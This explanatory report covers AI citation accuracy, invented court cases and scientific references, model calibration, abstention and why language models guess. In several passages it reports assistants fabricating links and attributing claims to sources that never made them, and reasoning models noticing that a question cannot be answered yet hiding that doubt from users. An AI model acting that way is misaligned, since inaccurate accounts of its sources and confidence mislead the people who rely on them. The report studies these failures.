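A system can easily improve one measure without helping the reader much. If the system dropped the museum link, precision would rise to 100%, but the passenger figure would still have no support. If it instead found a good source for sentence 5, both measures would be 75%.

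The results also depend on how strict the judge is. Suppose the newspaper reported the closure but not the fire. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way of training AI research agents, uses a language model to judge citations and accepts a citation if it supports some key points of the sentence. Precision would stay at 67% under that rule but fall to 33% if a citation had to support the whole sentence.

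Neither measure tells us whether the answer is true. The council may have the wrong year, and sentence 5 may be right.

### How the links get there

A system that answers from a collection of documents usually splits them into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then fetches the chunks closest to the question and gives them to the model, as *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* explains. The model writes its answer from this material and marks which chunk or page goes with which sentence. Web search works similarly, except that a search engine finds the pages.

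First, the search can return pages that resemble the question without answering it. When the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne asked Perplexity why Volodymyr Zelensky doesn't wear suits, the links included an article about the costumes of a Ukrainian band at Eurovision. Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico but used only three. The others included pieces on first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak.

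The model can also misread what it finds, or treat a lack of results as evidence. For example, Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

Some systems write the text first and look for matching pages afterwards, as Gemini's double-check feature did. A search for matching text can easily miss a better source that contradicts it. A 2025 comparison of adding citations afterwards with citing during writing found a trade-off between covering more claims and citing correctly (mentioned in Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026, *Cited but Not Verified*).

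Newspapers and news agencies license their articles to other sites, so an AI system may link to a syndicated copy instead of the original. The copy still counts as supporting the claim, but readers may credit the wrong outlet with the reporting, and the copy may lack later corrections.

Finally, the link may not work. The page may have moved, the site may block visitors who haven't paid, or the model may have made up a plausible address, as Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all did in the EBU study. Some of the invented links pointed to the broadcasters' own websites. Readers who click can't tell an invented page from a deleted one, so Norway's NRK worried they would think it had quietly removed articles on polarising topics.

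### Answers about the news

For the EBU and BBC study, the broadcasters put 30 questions that audiences had really asked to the free versions of four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They did so in 14 languages, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The ratings for sourcing, calculated from the published counts, were:

| Assistant | Significant issues | Some issues | No issues |
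|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 15% | 23% | 60% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 29% | 54% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 24% | 35% | 40% |
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 72% | 13% | 15% |

Overall, 31% of answers had a significant sourcing issue, but without Gemini the figure would have been 18%. The ratings combine unsupported claims with missing links, so they mix precision and recall. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to check. In one answer it listed key facts "according to CBC News", but none of its five links went to CBC.

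The prompts may have encouraged the false attributions. Each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the researchers suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster instead of finding its articles. People who don't ask for a particular outlet might see fewer false attributions. The wording of the prompts doesn't explain the answers without links as easily.

Finland's Yle called some of the references "ceremonial citations" because they gave an impression of research but didn't support the claims. In the experiments on irrelevant links, this kind of citation raised people's trust as long as they didn't check the links.

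The EBU does not seem to have published a repeat of the study in 2026. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default by October 2025, and its newest models are in the GPT-6.2 family, while Google's are in the Gemini 4 family. The only trend in the study is in the BBC's own set of AI answers, where the share with a significant issue of any kind fell from 51% in the BBC's first round of research to 37%.

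A few months before the EBU study, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify a news article from an excerpt. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* presents the results. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and asked every tool for each article's headline, original publisher, date and web address. That made 1,600 queries, according to Search Engine Land. The tools were ChatGPT search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek search, Copilot, Gemini, and search with xAI's Grok 2 and Grok 3.

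Fortune (2025) reported that when the tools were given a paragraph and asked where it came from, they were wrong more than 60% of the time and rarely admitted doubt. This is much worse than the EBU's result, but the task was different. Few people use AI this way, and a tool could fail at this task while citing good pages for ordinary questions. The test is a better guide to whether publishers get credit for their work. It is also old, since Grok 4 had replaced both of the Grok models tested by the end of 2025.

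### Medical answers and research reports

SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, tested whether the sources that language models cited for medical answers supported each statement. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that answers with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model had retrieved documents first. It adds that patients may lack the time, background or access to medical databases to check for themselves.

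The problem is larger in "deep research", a mode in which an AI system searches many times, reads the results and writes a long report with links. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PwC, tested 14 models on such reports. For every link, they checked whether the page opened, whether it was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim. Software did the first check and a language model the other two. These are the results for seven of the models:

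| Model | Page opened | Right topic | Supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Companies have since replaced most of these models, for example with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. We can't assume the replacements cite better, since Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2.

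The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true claim failed if the page didn't mention it. Their software also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the earlier sentences that had no link of their own, so a model that meant to source only its last sentence would fail on the others. The researchers describe 130 questions, but every success rate they publish is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model may have answered only 30.

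Other tests give higher figures. On DeepResearch Bench, which supplied some of the same questions, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In a third test, on 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports both results. The figures vary too widely to quote any single number as the rate at which AI citations support their claims. Even at 94%, about six citations in a report with a hundred would fail to do so.

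More searching seems to make AI systems' citations less likely to support their claims. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use their tools, for example to run a search. With a limit of two uses, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims. The figure fell to 46% with a limit of ten and 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell less, from 80% to 58%. The links still worked and led to relevant pages at every limit.

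The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. Longer reports may also contain more sentences that the software wrongly assigned to a link, which would make the fall look larger than it is. Either way, a long list of working links is poor evidence that a report is reliable.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions from around the world about material made up by AI. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it contained 1,398. On 10 October it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026).

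So the total tripled in under ten months. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve lawyers. Judges and prosecutors make the same mistake. The Supreme Court of Georgia suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order. A court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a November 2026 Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited an imaginary case, apparently from an AI answer to a web search.

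We can't use the database to work out how often AI invents cases, because it leaves out filings whose invented cases nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, apart from a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Some of the growth in the database must come from judges and opposing lawyers now knowing what to look for.

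They also seem to catch invented cases more easily than misused ones. Of the 50 newest entries in early May, 42 involved invented material and only 15 misrepresented a real source. In the tests of research reports, by contrast, almost every link worked, and the usual failure was that the source didn't support the claim. A lawyer who can't find a cited case has a clear complaint, but a real case cited for the wrong point can look like ordinary overstatement.

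Specialist legal tools still carry this risk. The entries from April 2026 include invented cases that courts linked to products from LexisNexis and to CoCounsel, a legal AI assistant. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

### Invented references in science

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four online collections (arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central). They searched for each title in scholarly databases. A small share had always failed to match because of typing errors or obscure works, but that share grew after 2022. The researchers treat the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated. By August 2025 this excess was 1.91% of references on SSRN, which mainly covers the social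 sciences and law, and between 0.2% and 0.4% in the other three collections. They estimate 146,932 hallucinated references for all of 2025, assuming the trends up to August continued.

An audit in The Lancet, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, gives a much lower count. His team checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers containing an invented reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

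Both audits used PubMed Central, but their results differ widely. The Lancet figures work out at about 4 invented references per 100,000 from January 2023 to February 2026, while Zhao and colleagues estimate about 270 per 100,000 for August 2025. The rise over time explains some of this gap, but most of it must come from the methods. The Lancet team counted only references that its software flagged as fabricated, and 91% of those flags were correct. Zhao and colleagues counted every unmatched title above the old baseline, which could include real works that the databases missed. The true number is very uncertain, though both audits found a steep rise.

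AI may not be responsible for every case. The Lancet team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use. They also found that these references were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. We would expect this pattern if authors accept a chatbot's suggestions and check only some of them.

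*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary that the journal PNAS retracted in July 2026. The commentary's writers had the identification numbers of the articles they wanted to cite and asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn them into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references in the published version could not be found in public databases. Looking up the numbers in the database that issued them would have given the right references, but a language model can write a plausible reference without looking anything up.

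Editors catch only some of these errors. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Some invented works now appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a quick search may seem to confirm that they exist.

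### Do AI systems cite the sources people approved?

Participants in the exercises on sources mostly favoured peer-reviewed science, recognised public bodies and the established press. There is little systematic evidence on how often AI systems cite each of these. The best evidence comes from the EBU study, which covers only news.

Radio-Canada counted 108 sources in ChatGPT's answers to its questions, and 58% were from Wikipedia. Suspilne found more than 40 uses of Wikipedia across the four assistants and complained that the Ukrainian version often contains errors. The prompts had all asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Wikipedia is not one of the three kinds of source that people had approved, though it is often accurate and its articles cite the press.

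Other choices were worse. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer on Chinese exports. ChatGPT used a Reddit thread to explain why eastern Germans vote for the AfD, a far-right party, although under the collective dialogue's rules on wars, AI should avoid forums. Asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited only two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. These official pages probably had the dates right, but they left out the constitutional changes that had allowed Putin to stay in office. Yle noted that the assistants often presented blogs, think tanks and news organisations side by side without indicating that some were more credible.

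These examples don't show what is typical, and publishers also limit what an assistant can cite. Many of the broadcasters normally block AI systems from their websites and lifted the blocks only for the test, so in everyday use assistants may cite the established press even less than they did in the study. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright, which the researchers think may explain why ChatGPT used Wikipedia so much. A company that wanted its assistant to cite the established news outlets the public prefers might first have to reach an agreement with them.

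## Does a model's stated confidence match how often it is right?

A model's stated confidence usually does not match its accuracy very closely. In tests from 2026, most leading models were overconfident, in one case by about 50 percentage points on extremely hard problems. Their confidence was still somewhat informative, because it tended to be higher for answers that turned out to be right. Little of this information reaches users, who normally see only the model's wording and a general warning that it can make mistakes.

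### Measuring the gap

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right. Its confidence on those answers is 20 percentage points too high. A real test includes answers at many levels of confidence, as in this invented example with 200 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 |
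| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 0 |
| 30% | 50 | 20 | 40% | 10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. If the gap is 20 points for 100 answers, zero for 50 and 10 points for another 50, the ECE is (100 × 20 + 50 × 0 + 50 × 10) ÷ 200, or 12.5 points. Real models state many different confidence levels, so researchers group the answers into bands, such as 80–89%, and the result depends partly on the bands they choose.

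The Brier score, which doesn't need bands, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. A perfect score is 0, and a model that always states 50% scores 0.25. The model in the example scores about 0.248. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) favours this measure because a model gets its best expected score by stating its actual confidence.

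A model can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero. The invented model, which got 120 of 200 answers right, could do this by stating 60% every time. To detect this, researchers also calculate how often a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half, which we call the ranking score. Guessing gives a score of 50%.

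| What the model states | ECE | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 60% or 30%, as above | 12.5 points | 0.248 | 63% |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 50% |
| 70%, 60% or 40% instead | 0 | 0.225 | 63% |

The model that always states 60% does better than the original on both ECE and the Brier score, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. No correction can fix this when every answer has the same confidence. The third version keeps the original ranking and corrects the numbers. This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to correct if we know a model's record.

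Kalai and colleagues use two extreme cases to show that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while a model that is always right and always states 0% confidence has the largest possible error.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns internally to an answer, the number it gives when asked how confident it is, or the wording it uses unprompted. The number is ordinary generated text, so it needn't match the internal probability, and the wording needn't match either one.

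In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5's internal probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 10 points. When people read the model's ordinary explanations and estimated how likely its answers were to be right, their estimates had an ECE of 26 points. The figures for PaLM 2 were 15 and 29.

Stated confidence numbers can be just as uninformative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small chat models that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but the signal behind their stated confidence was almost unrelated to it (cosine similarity below 0.04, where 0 means no relation). The test requires access to a model's internals, so outsiders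 can't repeat it on closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's internal probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after chat training.

Later work suggests that the effect depends on the kind of training and the kind of confidence, since RLHF can also improve the numbers a model gives for its confidence. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, saved at successive stages of training. Training on example responses and then on people's preferences generally improved the model's ability to abstain from answering. The final stage, which most resembles an exam because it rewards verifiably correct answers in mathematics and similar tasks, reduced that ability.

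### Numbers from recent models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models from six companies answer 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. The models could search the files, and they had to give a confidence score from 0 to 100. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in the other it also held irrelevant ones. These are the results for two of the models, calculated from the published confidence bands:

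| Model | Folder | Average confidence | Right answers | ECE in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant files only | 98% | 83% | 16 |
| | Irrelevant files added | 98% | 79% | 19 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant files only | 92% | 89% | 5 |
| | Irrelevant files added | 88% | 80% | 10 |

Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, acknowledges that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so both models may be less overconfident than they appear in the table. But grading errors can't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90% confidence to all 123 of its answers in the easier condition. In the harder condition, the six companies' models gave confidence of 80% or more to 72% of their wrong answers. A provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

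ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some needed calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a famous book, or for facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of about 0.188.

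| Model or person | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating their true chance of being right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating 50% confidence in every answer. The stronger models were slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. They stated about 25% confidence, the correct figure for a pure guess, but were right more often than that.

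The tie between the best models and the volunteer is a little misleading, because answering more questions correctly also improves a Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored about 0.143 by stating 83% confidence every time. The volunteer, who had web access and one minute per question, got 71% right and would have scored about 0.208 by always stating 71%. The volunteer's confidence therefore did more to separate right answers from wrong ones, though this was only one person.

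Models do much worse at predicting whether they can solve research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed 13, for example because someone had already solved the problem. On the remaining 87, the model did this:

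| Predicted chance | Conjectures | Settled | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's predictions implied that it would settle about 54 open conjectures, but it settled nine. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 51 points and its Brier score was 0.351. The predictions were still useful for choosing which conjectures to try first, with a ranking score of 71%. Four of the nine successes were among the 17 conjectures that the model gave at least a 75% chance.

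The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model chose problems it predicted it could solve, which favoured problems where its confidence was too high. Predicting success before starting is also harder than judging a finished answer.

### Expert questions and random numbers

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a test of 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models had failed, which favours questions that look easier to a model than they are. To measure calibration error, they square the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy, average the squares and take the square root, so large gaps count for more than they do in the ECE.

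When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, models typically answered less than 10% of questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80%, according to Scale Labs. By autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 55% correctly and had a calibration error of 39%. The lowest calibration error on the leaderboard was 20%.

Some of the apparent overconfidence came from mistakes in the test. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and tested the models again:

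| Model | Right answers, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73% → 63% |

The corrections lowered every model's error by seven to ten points, but most of the error remained. Models with similar accuracy still differed a good deal. For example, Gemini 3 Pro got slightly more answers right than Claude Opus 4.6 but was far more overconfident.

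A model's calibration error can fall even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined why o3 had an error of 34%, compared with 83% for the older o1. They replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers and got 36%, which was not significantly different. o3's scores were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, and on a test where most answers are wrong, lower average confidence reduces the error even if individual scores don't indicate which answers are right.

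On easy school mathematics, o3 was underconfident. It answered 97% of questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 84%, with a calibration error of 24%. When Han and colleagues also asked it to explain its confidence, the error fell to 9%, even though o3 gave no explanation. Because o3's stated confidence depends so much on how the request is worded, it is an unreliable guide to how likely the model is to be right.

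### Questions without an answer

A chatbot asked how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram can't work out the dose without the dog's weight, however much it knows about medicine. Kirichenko and colleagues collected more than 35,000 unanswerable questions like this one. Some lack necessary details, while others rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known or objective answer. They count a response as abstaining if it admits uncertainty or asks for the missing detail.

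Models from 2024 and early 2025 almost always declined to answer one set of questions whose answers are famously unknown, but almost never declined on one set of medical cases with missing information. Larger versions of the same model did hardly any better than small ones. The model that graded the responses agreed with human judges 88% of the time, so small differences in the results mean little.

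Newer models still have this problem. *TIAR* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six of the benchmark's datasets. In two of them, the model abstained on every question where it should have, but in the worst one it abstained on only 56% of such questions. It seldom abstained when it shouldn't have.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, with an option to abstain, and then replaced the right answer with another wrong one. A model that knows the answer should abstain much more often after the replacement, but the largest increase was only 11 percentage points. Even when the right answer was available, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions, the highest rate, while ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2%. A high abstention rate can therefore reflect general caution more than an ability to notice that no answer is right. However,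 a model that didn't know the answer could reasonably abstain both times, since removing the answer would make no difference.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On the questions in ConfidenceBench, this seems to improve calibration up to a point. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 with high effort. The improvement may come partly from more correct answers, since those also lower the Brier score.

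Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they came from and found that the reasoning versions were worse at declining to answer, abstaining 24% less on average when they should have. This was true even in mathematics and science, where their accuracy had improved. When the researchers let one of them reason for longer, it answered more of the answerable questions correctly but abstained no more often on unanswerable ones, and sometimes less often. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

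More recent tests gave similar results. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), models had to decide whether a robot could follow an instruction about a picture, and more reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models less likely to abstain. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that open reasoning models were worse at abstaining than both their non-reasoning versions and people. The comparison with people is a bit unfair, because participants saw examples first and then had to decide whether each question was answerable before responding.

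Models often notice problems with a question in their reasoning but don't mention them in the final answer. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning at most, yet carried on. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the reasoning that were left out of the final answer, and cases where the model had invented the missing detail. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models can recognise internally that a problem has no solution without telling the user.

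Longer reasoning probably helps when the model can work out the answer, but otherwise it gives the model more opportunity to become confident in an unsupported one.

### What does "likely" mean?

Even a model with good internal calibration has to put its doubt into words, and people don't agree on what the words mean. The UN's climate panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, while American intelligence analysts use it for 55% to 80%, and most chatbot users know neither scale. A claim with a 60% chance of being true is therefore "likely" by the analysts' definition but not by the panel's.

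Translation can turn a careful hedge into near-certainty. The German word *wohl*, for example, can mean "probably" or "no doubt", depending on the context. ConfidenceBench was entirely in English and had models give their confidence as numbers, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model would choose the right words in German or Mandarin.

Wording can still help a lot if it follows the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues found that with such wording, readers of GPT-3.5's explanations had an ECE of 15 points instead of 26 and a ranking score of 69% instead of 59%. A chatbot could also give a number with the word, such as "probably (about 70%)", which would avoid most of the ambiguity, provided the number was reliable.

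### Standing disclaimers and specific doubts

A notice under every answer that "AI can make mistakes" may be useful to a newcomer who thinks chatbots are infallible. But it doesn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be right, because it is the same for every answer. A model that always states 60% confidence has the same flaw, although it does give readers a number.

Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. If the chatbot only carries a general disclaimer that it can make mistakes, the user has to pick answers at random and will find about four of the errors. If it instead marks its 20 least certain answers and half of those are wrong, the user will find ten, so even an imperfect ranking can be much more useful than a disclaimer.

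Some of the public's demands nevertheless ask for little more than a disclaimer:

| Demand | Does a standing disclaimer satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Present the AI as not having definite answers (public constitution) | Yes |
| Always say that it is not a doctor and can make mistakes (dialogue on medical advice) | Yes, if it includes both points |
| Remind users that it makes mistakes (dialogue on wars) | Yes |
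| Be clear about admitting flaws (public constitution) | Only in general terms |
| Give no information without high confidence (public constitution) | No |
| Say how recent information is and whether anyone has verified it (dialogue on wars) | No |
| Point out conflicts in the evidence (dialogue on wars) | No |
| Say so when it doesn't know an answer (a PRISM participant) | No |

A company can meet the first three with one sentence of fixed text. The last four require the model to assess each answer, and the tests of unanswerable questions suggest that models often fail to do this or leave their doubts out of the answer. In the dialogues, the rule on recent and verified information about wars had slightly more support than the medical disclaimer. The votes were on different topics, but nothing in them suggests that people would accept a disclaimer in place of stated doubts about a particular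 answer.

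## Why do models guess, and what makes them stop?

Language models guess because pretraining teaches them to write plausible text whether or not they have learned the facts, and because much of their later training and testing rewards a lucky guess but not an "I don't know". Developers can reduce guessing by making a model check its answers or by penalising wrong answers during training. With either method, the model tends to give fewer right answers, so somebody has to decide how sure it should be before it answers.

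### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues approach the problem through an easier task than writing, which is telling valid statements from false ones. Suppose we have a list of statements about people's birthdays, half of them true and half with a random wrong date. We accept every statement to which a language model gives a probability above some cut-off. If this sorts the list badly, the model must be giving a good deal of probability to false statements, so it will sometimes write them. Kalai and colleagues prove that

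error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid statements ÷ false statements) − δ

The ratio is tiny for birthdays, because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's statements clear the cut-off and how often the training statements do. It should be small for a base model, which has had only pretraining, because pretraining rewards a close match to the training text.

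A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows rules, but no rule helps it tell a right birthday from a wrong one when the birthday never appeared in its training text. To estimate how common such unseen birthdays are, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further birthdays would be ones the model had never seen. A model that imitates the text would state these as readily as the others and get nearly all of them wrong, so it should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

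The exact bound has some corrections:

hallucination rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. *N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The bound holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified world where every question has one randomly chosen right answer. If *s* is 20%, *E* is 364 and *N* is 100 million, the minimum error rate is about 18%, less δ. If *N* is only 10,000, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound falls below zero and sets no minimum.

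Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those appear in the training text again and again. Adding honest admissions of not knowing to that text would not be enough to prevent errors, because the proof holds even when the text already contains many such admissions.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in simulations. Hallucination started near zero and rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases. It also made the model's probabilities match the data less closely, as we would expect from the formula, where a larger δ allows fewer errors.

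Rare facts don't account for every hallucination. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 every time. Language models read text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters awkward. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Invented references fit the theory less well. Published works usually appear in many places, such as authors' websites and other papers, so few should appear only once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing titles.

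### Exams with no penalty for guessing

None of this explains why hallucinations persist after later training. Kalai and colleagues regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models, because a program with a small database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and respond "I don't know" to all others.

They think it persists because most tests mark answers as simply right or wrong. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which scores responses from 1 to 10. It gives 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as hallucinations, so a guess can still score higher than "I don't know". Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and models, and a model that abstains when unsure will look worse than one that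 guesses.

Kalai and colleagues show this by repeating the SimpleQA comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. Without information about the scoring, GPT-5-mini again gave fewer right answers (16% against 21%) and far fewer wrong ones (21% against 77%). But when the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini gave more right answers than o4-mini (22% against 20%). Its lower share of right answers in the first test was therefore due to less guessing rather than less knowledge.

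The extra guesses also show that GPT-5-mini had usually been right to abstain. Its right answers rose by 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by 56. If its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

### When does a guess pay?

A test can discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

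*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering beats abstaining if this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, or *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2 by mistake, and the later version has 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. The same 60% chance has a different value under other rules:

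| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

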